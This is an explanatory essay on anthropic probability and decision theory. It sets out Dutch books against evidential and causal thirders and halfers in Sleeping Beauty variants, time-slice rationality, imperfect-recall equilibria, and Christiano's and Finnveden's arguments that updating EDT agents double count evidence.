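Which beliefs avoid a loss also depends on how much Beauty cares about her other awakenings. Suppose she can spend her winnings before she falls asleep again and cares only about what she receives at the current awakening. An evidential thirder then has no reason to double the $5, so she values Briggs's bet at about −$3.33 and refuses it. An equally selfish halfer accepts Hitchcock's awakening bet even if she follows EDT. If avoiding Dutch books determined what evidential agents should believe, selfish ones should be thirders and unselfish ones halfers. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which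 beliefs should vary in this way.

Some critics reply that beliefs serve only to guide choices, so nothing else could justify them. DiGiovanni asks them to imagine a life with only one decision, and so no sequence of bets for a bookie to exploit. A person in that position would still want reasonable beliefs about the world.

His argument for SIA doesn't mention betting. He splits the probability of having your evidence in a given world into two factors:

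P(you exist in w) × P(you are one of the observers with this evidence, given that you exist in w)

If you are equally likely to be any observer in the world, the second factor is the share of observers who have your evidence. If you were also more likely to exist in a world with more observers, the first factor is proportional to their number. The product is proportional to the number of observers with your evidence, as SIA requires. If each awakening counts as an observer, tails has two and heads has one, so Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/3.

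Both assumptions can be disputed. A believer in minimal-reference-class SSA says that you were bound to be the particular person you are. One reader of the essay complained that DiGiovanni calls the alternative plausible without giving a reason to prefer it. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for the rival view, but he claims that any case against SIA should be made on such grounds, not on how SIA combines with EDT.

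### Time-slice rationality

DiGiovanni draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden to explain why the later Beauty has no obligation to the earlier one. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden argues that what a *time-slice*, a person as she is at one moment, should believe doesn't directly depend on what the person believes at other times. He also argues that her beliefs about her own past or future opinions play the same role as her beliefs about other people's.

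One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence without settling that question, so he concludes that the requirements of rationality shouldn't refer to personal identity over time.

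Hedden objects that diachronic Dutch books assume the point in dispute. Two people can each act reasonably and still produce a result that is bad for both. A diachronic Dutch book shows irrationality only if the same cannot happen between two time-slices of one person.

He illustrates this with a book against someone who departs from conditionalization, comparing her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Briggs's book has the same structure. If e is 30 cents, an evidential thirder's expected totals are as follows.

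| Bets taken | Valued on Sunday | Valued on waking |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −$4.10 | −$4.10 |
| Sunday bet only | +$0.45 | −$4.60 |
| Awakening bet only | −$4.55 | +$0.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Beauty does better by accepting the first bet on Sunday, whatever she does later, and by accepting the second when she wakes, whatever she did on Sunday. Her Sunday and waking selves would both rather she accept neither bet than both, but neither self can choose for the other.

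Beauty's selves want the same money, unlike the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma, who don't care about each other. Hedden replies that each self's preferences should already include any concern for the others. The earlier and later selves in a diachronic Dutch book lose because they disagree about which bets are likely to pay, not because they are selfish.

Critics might instead say that the agent faces contradictory demands, because she ought to take each of the two bets but ought not to take both. Hedden denies that she ought not to take both. Performing a sequence of acts requires the cooperation of later selves, so no single self can choose the whole sequence. In his view, rationality evaluates individual decisions.

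This defence also excuses the agent in Lewis's book, so anyone who uses it to protect the evidential thirder gives up the classic argument for conditionalization. Hedden accepts this and replaces conditionalization with the rule that a person's probabilities at any time should equal the one rational prior conditional on all the evidence she has then. An agent who follows this rule and never forgets anything will look like an ordinary conditionalizer, but what she should believe depends on her present evidence rather than her past opinions. This answer requires a unique rational prior, which many philosophers reject.

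Hedden's reply prevents the Dutch book from refuting someone who already accepts time-slice rationality, but it has less force for someone who thinks a person's plans over time should fit together.

### Intentions that don't bind

In a later essay, DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to separate commitments from intentions. Beauty might resolve on Sunday to refuse the second bet. But when she wakes, she still expects to gain from it, and in DiGiovanni's view her resolution doesn't oblige her to refuse, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. She needs something that removes the option, such as giving her money to a friend who won't return it until Wednesday. If e is 30 cents, this arrangement would be worth up to $4.55 to her on Sunday.

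One objection is that rational people follow through on their intentions, and some time always passes between intending and acting. DiGiovanni answers that in most cases either the person learns nothing relevant in between or the intention already settles what she will do. Sleeping Beauty's case is different on the thirder's view, because her probabilities change and she still has a choice to make.

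People also seem to bind themselves by willpower, for example when they plan to go to the gym. DiGiovanni thinks such plans work because they change how the later self feels about the options. Someone who has made the effort to get to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home. DiGiovanni doubts that a similar effort would make a person in Transparent Newcomb feel worse about taking both boxes once she can see the money.

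He concedes that convincing oneself in advance that updateless choice is rational may be useful, if that belief would change one's later behaviour. But this justification requires an earlier self who would benefit, as Beauty has on Sunday. Someone who has always existed in a world with an unknown number of observers has had no earlier moment at which to commit, so the usefulness of a commitment can't settle what she should believe about her place in that world.

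### Agents that modify themselves

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, raised a different objection in the discussion of DiGiovanni's 2024 essay. An agent may expect its future self to act against its present preferences, but not want to commit to a particular policy because its future self will be better at working out the best choice. Dai thinks such an agent should modify itself to become updateless and remove any special concern for its own future position, so that it no longer favours one copy of itself over another.

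Dai expects such situations to be common. Most agents existing at any moment would then either be descended from agents that had modified themselves or have been updateless from the start. If DiGiovanni's way of updating is correct, it would be strange for almost no agent to use it.

DiGiovanni agrees about the modification but says that an agent should use the probabilities it has when it modifies itself as its fixed prior. If Beauty modified herself on Sunday, she would keep her probability of heads at 1/2 and refuse Briggs's second bet. If she first got the chance after waking, she would start from 1/3 and have no reason to refuse. The prospect of modification therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid updating on evidence it already has.

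Dai replied that most agents would still have stopped updating long ago. This doesn't trouble DiGiovanni, because those agents' predecessors bound them not to update. Nobody bound him, so he expects a different policy to be best for him.

The exchange then turned to which prior a person should adopt. Dai imagined resolving today to become updateless with respect to today's prior once the relevant philosophical problems have been solved. At that point, he could reflect that at 15 he would have made the same resolution with an even earlier prior, had he known about updatelessness. Dai asked why he shouldn't correct for that accidental ignorance by acting as if he had made the earlier resolution. Humans don't run a fixed decision algorithm that could settle the question, so Dai thinks the answer depends on philosophical arguments that nobody has yet worked out.

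DiGiovanni denies that there is any accident to correct. A hypothetical predecessor might have preferred a different plan, but that does not make the present choice a mistake by the chooser's own standards. Another reader questioned why any earlier self should have that authority, since later selves know more, and asked whether Dai would have wanted his ten-year-old self to set his values permanently.

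## Conitzer's book against evidential agents who do not use SIA

Briggs advised followers of EDT to be halfers, because an evidential halfer counts the repetition of a bet only once, in her payoffs. Halfers still rely on this defence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) answers Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. But Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015) drops this assumption, and the evidential halfer then accepts bets that guarantee a loss.

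### The white, black and grey rooms

In Conitzer's variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. Only the colour of the room varies. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", decides the colour of Tuesday's room. If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands opposite, Tuesday's room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black.

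On Sunday the bookie sells Beauty a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin landed opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room. The columns below give the rooms on Monday and Tuesday, and each sequence has probability 1/4.

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
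|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday bet | none | +$9 | +$9 | none |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1, so Beauty takes it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three sequences remain possible, and each contains exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders both give each sequence a probability of 1/3. They agree that the second coin landed opposite with probability 2/3.

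If she follows EDT, she expects to make the same choice in a black room as in a white one. Accepting then wins $18 if the coin landed opposite, and she values it at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = $4

She accepts, and she accepts in a black room by the same reasoning. A follower of CDT counts only the present bet, values it at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −$2, and refuses.

The bookie needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see. She would accept the bets even if he explained his whole plan on Sunday, so the book is not deceptive by Briggs's test.

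Conitzer wakes Beauty twice in every state to prevent halfers from disputing her beliefs. They can dispute them in Michael Titelbaum's similar *Technicolor Beauty*, which adds randomly coloured paper to the original problem. On the usual halfer rule, seeing red paper lowers the probability of heads to 1/3, which some halfers reject. In Conitzer's white room, a halfer could reach a different answer by ignoring grey awakenings and comparing white ones only with black ones. She would then give "opposite" a probability of one half, value the bet at −$3 and refuse it. Conitzer objects that ignoring the grey room is hard to justify except by pointing to where the bookie offers his bets.

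### The loss without the Sunday bet

If Beauty takes only the bets at her awakenings, she loses $24 on grey and wins $18 on opposite, for an ex ante expected loss of $3. A fair hedge would pay her $21 on grey and cost her $21 on opposite. The Sunday bet leaves her a dollar better off than this hedge in each state, so adding it turns her expected loss of $3 into a certain loss of $2.

If we treat the awakening bets as the base problem, the Sunday bet is the side-bet. If the base problem has no payoffs, as in the original Sleeping Beauty case, both kinds of bet are side-bets. If Beauty could commit on Sunday, she would take only the Sunday bet.

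Judged by the prior, her mistake is to leave out the fourth sequence, black then grey. In a white room she knows that it didn't happen. But it is the only sequence in which a bet in a black room loses, so she counts the gains from betting in black rooms and leaves out the loss. Her $4 is an average over the other three sequences. Including the fourth gives 3/4 × $4 − 1/4 × $24 = −$3. The updateful agent at the lamp made a similar omission when the predictor charged $20 on green.

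### Evidence from one room about another

The book depends on the premise that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black room, although she can tell the rooms apart. If she treated the choices as independent, she would value the bet at −$2 and refuse it, whether she followed EDT or CDT.

Conitzer finds this escape unappealing. If we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to treat people on her right kindly too, unless we know of a relevant difference, such as poor hearing in one ear. A defender of EDT could add such a difference to the story, such as a neurological examination showing that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But the examination could equally show that colour doesn't influence her decisions, and the book only has to succeed in one version of the case.

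The two choices also don't have to match perfectly. Let k be the amount by which accepting in a white room, rather than refusing, raises Beauty's probability of accepting in a black one. Accepting is then better than refusing by

2/3 × 9(1 + k) − 1/3 × 24 = 6k − 2

dollars, so she accepts if k is above 1/3. The bookie can exploit a weaker connection by changing the stakes. A bet that wins $9 on opposite and loses y dollars on grey has a negative ex ante value if y is above 18, and she accepts it if y is below 18(1 + k). Some losing bet therefore exists for every k above zero, although the expected loss can't exceed 9k dollars.

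An evidential agent could set k to zero if she already knew what she would do in a black room. But a general policy of ignoring such evidence would lose her money. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, an updateful EDT agent gets $9,900 only because her choice on heads is evidence about her choice on tails, where she would observe something different. So an agent who wants EDT's advantage in that case can't reject Conitzer's premise outright.

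Conitzer mentions a narrower fallback that applies EDT only when an act is evidence about the environment, such as a predictor's decision, and not when it is evidence about similar choices. He isn't sure this restriction would be coherent.

The book doesn't require memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. The researchers wake only the first with probability 1/4, only the second with probability 1/4, and both, in separate rooms, with probability 1/2. The women divide the Sunday bet, and each accepts the later bet when she wakes, so they lose $2 in every state. Conitzer is less confident that this result shows irrationality, since rational people can do badly together in a prisoner's dilemma. But the two women, unlike those prisoners, have the same preferences.

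### Why Briggs's proof does not apply

Briggs's proof relies on causal thirders and evidential halfers both accepting a bet only if its ex ante value, counting every repetition, is positive. If Beauty's information varies, a causal thirder counts only the awakenings at which she has the same information as now. The halfer's calculation also includes whatever she expects to win at awakenings where she has other information. If her present choice is no evidence about those bets, this amount is the same whether she accepts or refuses, so it doesn't affect her decision. In the white room the amount does depend on her choice, because accepting makes her expect to accept in a black room too.

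Conitzer explains that, from a causal thirder's viewpoint, the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that usually cancel. She counts the effects of her act at every awakening *like* the present one, and she fails to give extra weight to worlds with several awakenings *indistinguishable* from it. White and black awakenings are alike but distinguishable, so she makes the first mistake without the second to offset it.

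### Results for games of imperfect recall

Oesterheld and Conitzer have since analysed the pairings of beliefs and decision theories for games of imperfect recall in general. In these games, decision points that the agent can't tell apart form an *information set*, and a policy assigns a probability to each act at each set. A policy is an *equilibrium* for an agent if she doesn't expect to gain by departing from it at any information set she reaches.

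To assess a departure, a CDT agent imagines changing only her present act. An EDT agent, as Tewolde and colleagues define her, imagines making the same change at every point in the current information set, but nowhere else.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for EDT with the halving rule, and that every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium for CDT with SIA. The first result holds because an EDT agent using the halving rule compares the ex ante values of policies that differ at one information set, and none of these policies can have a higher ex ante value than the optimal one.

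For CDT, the result follows from a formula that Tewolde and colleagues reprove. If an agent slightly raises the probability of act a at an information set, the rate at which her ex ante value changes is

(expected visits to the information set) × (value of a under CDT with SIA)

No small shift of probability between acts can raise the ex ante value of the best policy. A causal thirder who follows that policy therefore finds no act better than those she already uses.

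Hitchcock's book against causal halfers and Briggs's book against evidential thirders show that the other two pairings have no such guarantee. An evidential thirder can also forgo a gain in a game without a bookie. In one of Conitzer's examples, Beauty chooses Left or Right at each awakening. Left pays $5 on heads, and Right pays $2 at each awakening on tails. The expected payoff ex ante is $2.50 for Left and $2 for Right. But the evidential thirder compares 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 with 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3 and chooses Right, forgoing 50 cents on average.

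DiGiovanni says that Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a book against EDT combined with SSA and a maximal reference class. SSA with this reference class favours worlds in which a larger share of all observers have one's evidence.

The theorem about evidential halfers is consistent with Conitzer's book because they describe different EDT agents. White and black rooms belong to different information sets, and no sequence contains two white rooms. An EDT agent who considers changing only her choice in the current set therefore counts one bet, values it at −$2 and refuses. She avoids the book only because the theorem's definition of EDT excludes the evidence that the book relies on.

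### Policies that are equilibria but not optimal

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that an agent who already expects to follow the ex ante optimal policy won't want to abandon it, not that she will choose it in the first place. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses among L, C and R at one information set, which she may visit twice without knowing it, and between X and Y at another. Playing L, then R, then X pays $5, playing R and then Y pays $1, and everything else pays nothing.

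| Policy | Ex ante value | Equilibrium for EDT with halving? | Equilibrium for CDT with SIA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, with X planned at the other set | $0 | No | Yes |
| R, then Y | $1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | $1.25 | Yes | Yes |

A causal thirder who expects to play C has no reason to change, because she would have to depart from her plan twice to win $5. An EDT agent abandons C because both departures occur at the same information set, so she can consider them together. But she can still settle on R and then Y, because to do better she would have to change her choices at both information sets together.

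A bookie could exploit a causal thirder. Suppose Beauty wakes on two days, and each time the bookie offers her a contract that costs 50 cents to sign and fines her $10 if she signs on only one day. If she expects to sign on the other day, she signs now to avoid the fine, and she loses $1 for certain. Refusing on both days is also an equilibrium and costs nothing. Briggs's proof doesn't cover this contract because it assumes accepting a bet has no effects beyond its stated payoff. An EDT agent refuses because she expects to make the same choice on both days.

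Equilibria are easier to guarantee than optimal choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game of imperfect recall, including those with several players, has an equilibrium of the causal kind. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a single player is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. An updateless agent with limited computing power could therefore also miss the optimum.

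### Predictors that run simulations

CDT with SIA can also endorse the ex ante optimum in problems with predictors, if the agent thinks she may be part of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues consider a Newcomb predictor that is right 75 percent of the time, and they model it as a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box.

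Under SIA, the agent gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box gains her $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 otherwise, so it is better on average by

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

The agent makes 1.5 decisions on average, and multiplying by 1.5 gives $499,000, the difference between the ex ante values of taking one box and taking both.

The same method can handle a less regular connection. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora decides twice without remembering the first decision and must cooperate both times for it to count. Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 units of utility, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

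F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can reason as if Theodora runs three simulations of her on each occasion, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. This makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA she gives probability 6/7 to being simulated. Her ex ante value is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². A causal thirder has three equilibria.

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
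|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. Dorothea is unlikely to remain at 0.36, because a small move in either direction gives her a reason to move further. But always defecting is stable, even though it is worse than the best policy.

Cooper and colleagues also propose a rule for self-locating beliefs that doesn't require literal simulations. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, including a prediction. Their results assume that once the policies of other parts of the environment are fixed, those parts act independently at different times.

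### Red jackets and partly matching choices

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* interprets the theorem about evidential halfers as having two conditions. Agents must act alike exactly when they have the same evidence, and each must care about the others' payoffs as much as her own. Conitzer's book does not meet the first condition, because its agents act alike on different evidence. DiGiovanni also suggests a case in which agents with the same evidence may act differently.

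It is a version of the room where a coin toss gives a red jacket to one of ten people, picked at random, on heads and to all ten on tails. Each wearer may take a bet that wins 1 + C dollars on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the draw, a policy of accepting is worth

0.05(1 + C) − 0.5

dollars to each person, which is negative if C is below 9.

A wearer who uses minimal-reference-class SSA still gives heads a probability of one half. Suppose she follows EDT and cares equally about everyone's money. Let k be the amount by which her accepting, rather than refusing, raises each other wearer's probability of accepting. She values the bet at

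½(1 + C) − ½(1 + 9k) = ½(C − 9k)

If k is 0.5 and C is 6, she values it at 75 cents and accepts, although a policy of accepting costs the group $1.50 on average under the prior. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts for any positive C, even if all the wearers are certain to make the same choice.

SIA gives tails a probability of 10/11, so an equally unselfish EDT agent who uses SIA accepts only if C is above 9 + 90k.

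| k | Minimal-reference-class SSA accepts if | SIA accepts if | Accepting is better ex ante if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C > 0 | C > 9 | C > 9 |
| 0.5 | C > 4.5 | C > 54 | C > 9 |
| 1 | C > 9 | C > 99 | C > 9 |

When choices only partly match, one rule accepts bets with an expected loss, and the other forgoes bets with an expected gain. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that minimal-reference-class SSA is false, because he rejects choosing beliefs by how well they suit a theory of choice. He argues that critics who do choose beliefs this way can't assume that refusing to update always gives the best ex ante result.

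He offers the example tentatively and knows of no peer-reviewed case of this kind. The wearers know they all deliberate the same way, so their choices might differ only because of unconscious influences, and k could be close to 1. If k is 0.95, an unselfish wearer chooses wrongly only when C is between 8.55 and 9, and the group's expected loss is less than 23 cents.

The selfish wearer's loss can also be explained more simply by her failure to conditionalize. She was in the room before the draw, when her chance of getting a jacket was 1/10 on heads and 1 on tails, so ordinary conditionalization gives heads a probability of 1/11 once she sees her jacket. She stays at one half, so Lewis's book already applies to her. A cleaner test of partial correlation would leave out the people without jackets, so that heads produces one observer and tails produces ten. An unselfish evidential halfer would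 still accept whenever C exceeded 9k, and the group's ex ante value would still be negative for C below 9.

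## The calculator bet and counting the same evidence twice

Briggs's Dutch book works against an evidential thirder because the second tails awakening raises both her probability of tails and her payoff on tails. Ordinary evidence can lead to the same double counting, even when nobody forgets anything and the number of people is fixed.

### The deciders

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed a puzzle of this kind in 2009, about people whom an experimenter creates in green and red rooms. Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong reader, replaced the rooms with marbles, so the puzzle no longer needs copies. If a fair coin lands heads, a bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and if it lands tails, 2 green and 18 red. Twenty people each draw a marble from the bucket and see only their own.

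Everyone who draws green is a decider. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the people care only about how many paperclips exist. If all the deciders accept an offer, the experimenter creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they disagree, he destroys five.

Before the draw, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip, so everyone wants the deciders to refuse. A person who then draws green updates her probability of heads to 0.9. She expects the other deciders to choose as she does, since they have the same evidence and goal. Accepting now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 paperclips, so she accepts.

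Her probability of 0.9 is correct, and she could safely use it in a private bet on the coin. But if the coin lands heads, 18 deciders each credit themselves with the same paperclip. If each decider counted only an equal share of the outcome, she would value accepting at 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1. Multiplying this by the average number of deciders, ten, gives the ex ante value of −1.

*SUDT*, a LessWrong essay on updateless reasoning, classifies the puzzle as a type of counterfactual mugging. The comparison makes sense because someone who draws green ignores the cases in which she would have drawn red, much as the agent in the mugging ignores heads. If she had drawn red, she would have given tails a probability of 0.9 and valued the deciders' acceptance at 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. The average of this and 0.6, her value on green, is −1.

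CDT doesn't settle whether to accept the bet. A causal decider accepts if she expects the others to accept and refuses if she expects them to refuse, because disagreement would destroy five paperclips.

### Christiano's calculator

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to everyday evidence in *EDT with updating double counts*. An agent gives a probability of one half to a mathematical statement X, such as that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. Her calculator, which gives a wrong answer at random 1 percent of the time, shows X as true. She can bet on X, winning $1 if it is true and losing $1,000 if it is false.

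If she considers only her own money, the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so she refuses. She would risk at most $99 to win $1.

Now suppose that N copies of her face the same decision, each with her own calculator, and that she cares about their total winnings. About 0.99N copies see "true" if X is true, and about 0.01N see it if X is false. An updateful EDT agent who sees "true" expects all the others who see it to choose as she does. She values accepting at

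0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ +0.88N

dollars, and accepts. By the prior, the same policy is worth

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ −4.5N

dollars. She would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if X had a probability of about 99.99 percent.

The four possible combinations of X and her own result show where the two calculations differ.

| X | Her calculator | Prior probability | Total winnings of the copies who bet |
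|---|---|---|---|
| True | "true" | 0.495 | +$0.99N |
| False | "true" | 0.005 | −$10N |
| True | "false" | 0.005 | +$0.99N |
| False | "false" | 0.495 | −$10N |

When she sees "true", she discards the last two rows. The last row contains nearly all of the expected loss. In that row, her own calculator is right, but a few copies with wrong answers take the bet and lose $1,000 each. In the white room, Conitzer's Beauty similarly leaves out the sequence in which only the black-room bet is offered.

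### What the bet needs

Christiano makes four assumptions about the agent. She has impartial values, so she cares about the total earned and not about who earns it. She lives in a very big universe with many copies of herself who face the same decision. She treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty. And she updates on what she sees before she compares acts.

A selfish agent refuses the bet, so accepting it requires some impartiality, but a little is enough if there are many copies. If she values a copy's dollar at a fraction f of her own, the others add about 0.88fN dollars to the value of accepting. This outweighs her own $9.01 loss once fN is above about 10. With a million copies, f can be as low as about one in 100,000.

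A very big universe makes the copies plausible, and Christiano gives no-collapse interpretations of quantum mechanics as the best reason to believe in one. But the argument would also work for a hundred people in one building who reason alike and share a bank account. One reader of the essay objected that EDT doesn't apply to someone who values people in other possible worlds. Another replied that the copies all live in one world, so their total winnings are an ordinary outcome.

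The calculators must fail independently. If a single fault gave every copy the same wrong answer, all N would see "true" or none would. The bet would then be worth 0.99N − 0.01 × 1,000N = −9.01N dollars to the agent, and she would refuse.

X doesn't have to be mathematical and could be the result of a single coin toss, but it must be the same fact for everyone. If each copy had her own unrelated statement to check, about half of them would see "true", and 99 percent of those would be right. The agent could then predict a total loss of about $4.5N and would refuse even after updating.

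### Completing the book

So far, the agent loses only in expectation, because the copies come out ahead if X is true. A bookie can make the loss certain with a hedge. Before any copy uses her calculator, he offers each one an even-odds bet against X with a stake of $5.495.

| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against X | −$5.495N | +$5.495N |
| Bet after the calculator shows "true" | +$0.99N | −$10N |
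| Total | −$4.505N | −$4.505N |

The first bet is fair by the prior, and the bookie can add a cent per copy to make it attractive.

The loss is certain only for the group. If X is false, 99 percent of the copies see "false", never take the second bet, and finish about $5.50 ahead. The other 1 percent lose about $994.50 each. An agent who cares only about herself would not regard this as a sure loss, but she would also have refused the second bet.

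If the bookie withdraws both bets, the copies lose nothing, as in Sleeping Beauty. But many everyday choices depend on imperfect evidence, such as whether to donate to a charity after reading a favourable study. In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, a thread of notes on LessWrong, Finnveden argues that these failures arise in "very mundane situations" and look like avoidable accounting errors. He is sympathetic to EDT, so it troubles him that an updateful EDT agent can do worse than a CDT agent, in addition to missing the gains that updateless choice would bring.

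A commenter disputes the word "mundane". Even if we have always lived in a very big universe, we have never experienced the consequences of many copies of ourselves acting together, so our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable.

### Which count to remove

Christiano attributes the problem to the agent using the calculator's result twice. She uses it to raise her probability of X, and again when she works out how many copies share her observation if X is true. An EDT agent who cares about everyone can't avoid the second use, because her choice is evidence about what all those copies do. Christiano therefore proposes dropping the first use, so that the agent keeps her prior and asks how well things go, on average, if agents who see "true" accept the bet.

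The rules for counting observers lead to the same diagnosis. Both possible worlds contain someone who sees "true", so minimal-reference-class SSA excludes neither and leaves the probability of X at one half. SIA raises it to 0.99.

| Agent | Probability of X | Bets she counts | Most she would risk to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.99 | Her own | $99 |
| EDT with minimal-reference-class SSA | 0.5 | Everyone's | $99 |
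| EDT with SIA | 0.99 | Everyone's | $9,801 |
| CDT with minimal-reference-class SSA | 0.5 | Her own | $1 |

The best limit according to the prior is $99. The agent in the last row bets as if she had never looked at her calculator, so she turns down good bets. CDT agents need to update to act sensibly in ordinary cases like this one.

In a large world with enough randomness, someone makes every possible observation, so minimal-reference-class SSA excludes no possibilities and an EDT agent who uses it is already updateless. In smaller worlds, this form of SSA can still exclude some. If nobody sees a full box in one version of Transparent Newcomb, an agent who does see one excludes that version and takes both boxes. A commenter on the essay concludes that EDT works well without any updating, so this remaining update seems unnecessary.

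Christiano has to explain why updating seems so obviously right. He argues that its usual justifications concern betting odds or the counting of observers, and that neither establishes which probabilities an impartial agent should use to calculate total utility. If a belief is the odds at which someone bets, then beliefs result from EDT's decisions and are not an input to them. An agent who keeps her prior of one half still bets at 99 to 1 after seeing "true", so an observer would think she had updated.

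He treats some of the remaining disagreement as a question of values. Two copies, A and B, each have a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2, and B's button does nothing. Before they know which copy they are, both want to press, since the policy is worth 50 cents to each in expectation. Once A sees her label, she no longer wants to press if she is selfish, but she still wants to if she also cares about B. On this view, agents can benefit from becoming updateless because it amounts to an agreement to care about each other.

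### Proofs in place of calculators

Updating on a mathematical proof can cause the same problem, as Finnveden shows in the discussion of *EDT with updating double counts*. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be independent statements, each with probability one half, and let X be the claim that both are true. Two agents who reason alike each try to prove one statement, the first Y₁ and the second Y₂. Each succeeds if her statement is true, and neither has time to try the other.

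The first agent proves Y₁, so her probability of X rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $2 if it is false. If X is true, the other agent has also found a proof and accepts the same bet, so they win $2 between them. If X is false, only the first agent bets, and she loses $2. An EDT agent who cares about their combined payoff values the bet at 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $2 = $0, so she accepts if offered any small bonus.

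Under the prior, both agents bet and win with probability 1/4, and exactly one bets and loses with probability 1/2. The policy's expected value is therefore 0.25 × $2 − 0.5 × $2 = −50 cents.

In May 2026 he added a Dutch book with two trades. The agent takes the first before she tries to prove her statement, and the bookie offers the second only if she succeeds.

| | X true | Her statement true, X false | Her statement false |
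|---|---|---|---|
| First trade | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | $0 |
| Second trade | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | no offer |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

The first trade is worth 2.5 cents to her. Once she has a proof, she counts the winnings of both agents if X is true, so she values the second trade at 0.5 × 2 × 70 − 0.5 × 120 = 10 cents. Together, the trades either lose money or break even, which makes this a weak Dutch book. A third bet that wins 5 cents if her statement is true and loses 5 cents if it is false would make the loss certain.

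Another commenter points out that the trades closely match Conitzer's book against two women who share an account, with the two proofs replacing the white and black rooms. The commenter also argues that mathematics isn't essential, because the agents could run conclusive experiments on two independent features of the universe instead of proving theorems.

This version depends on an agent treating her choice as evidence about someone who has proved a different statement. If she considers only people who proved the same statement, she accepts nothing worse than even odds, which is also the limit set by the prior. The calculator bet requires only that she expect people who see the same result to make the same choice. Finnveden considers the case against updating on proofs weaker than the case against updating on observations. A lottery example he uses against updating on observations doesn't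 seem to carry over to proofs, and he thinks people encounter unreliable evidence about mathematics more often than claims they have proved only one part of.

### Finding a prior without learning

If neither kind of updating is safe for EDT, the agent has to act on a prior, and Finnveden doubts that real agents have one that is complete and consistent. A person can give a probability when asked, but her answers to many such questions would contradict each other. Building a consistent prior takes reasoning, which seems to involve the updates she is trying to avoid.

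Open-minded updatelessness is a possible solution, since it lets an agent revise her prior when she becomes aware of new possibilities. Jesse Clifton, who helped develop the idea, adds that the agent may also revise her prior by reflecting on how to choose priors. Finnveden finds the proposal hard to assess because he doesn't know how growth in awareness is supposed to work in practice.

One commenter suggests that the beliefs an agent needs before she can use EDT may be safe from double counting. Double counting in the proof case requires one agent to know something that her counterpart does not. If the counterpart can reason in the same way without knowing Y₁, then Y₁ can't be one of these basic beliefs. Finnveden replies that this works only if all agents with correlated choices share the same basic beliefs, which he thinks is unlikely. Two agents might build their priors from different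 starting sets of sentences, such as those about what they may observe or what they value, and still reason similarly enough for their choices to match.

### Buy and copy

The only bookie in his other example is a lottery seller. The agent has $10 and cares only about how much money reaches a charity. A $10 lottery ticket has a 1 percent chance of winning $100. She can also easily create up to 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she chooses.

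She considers a plan called "buy and copy":

1. She buys the ticket.
2. If it loses, she makes no copies.
3. If it wins, she donates the $100 and creates 1,000 copies of herself, each in her present state of mind as she considers whether to commit to this plan.

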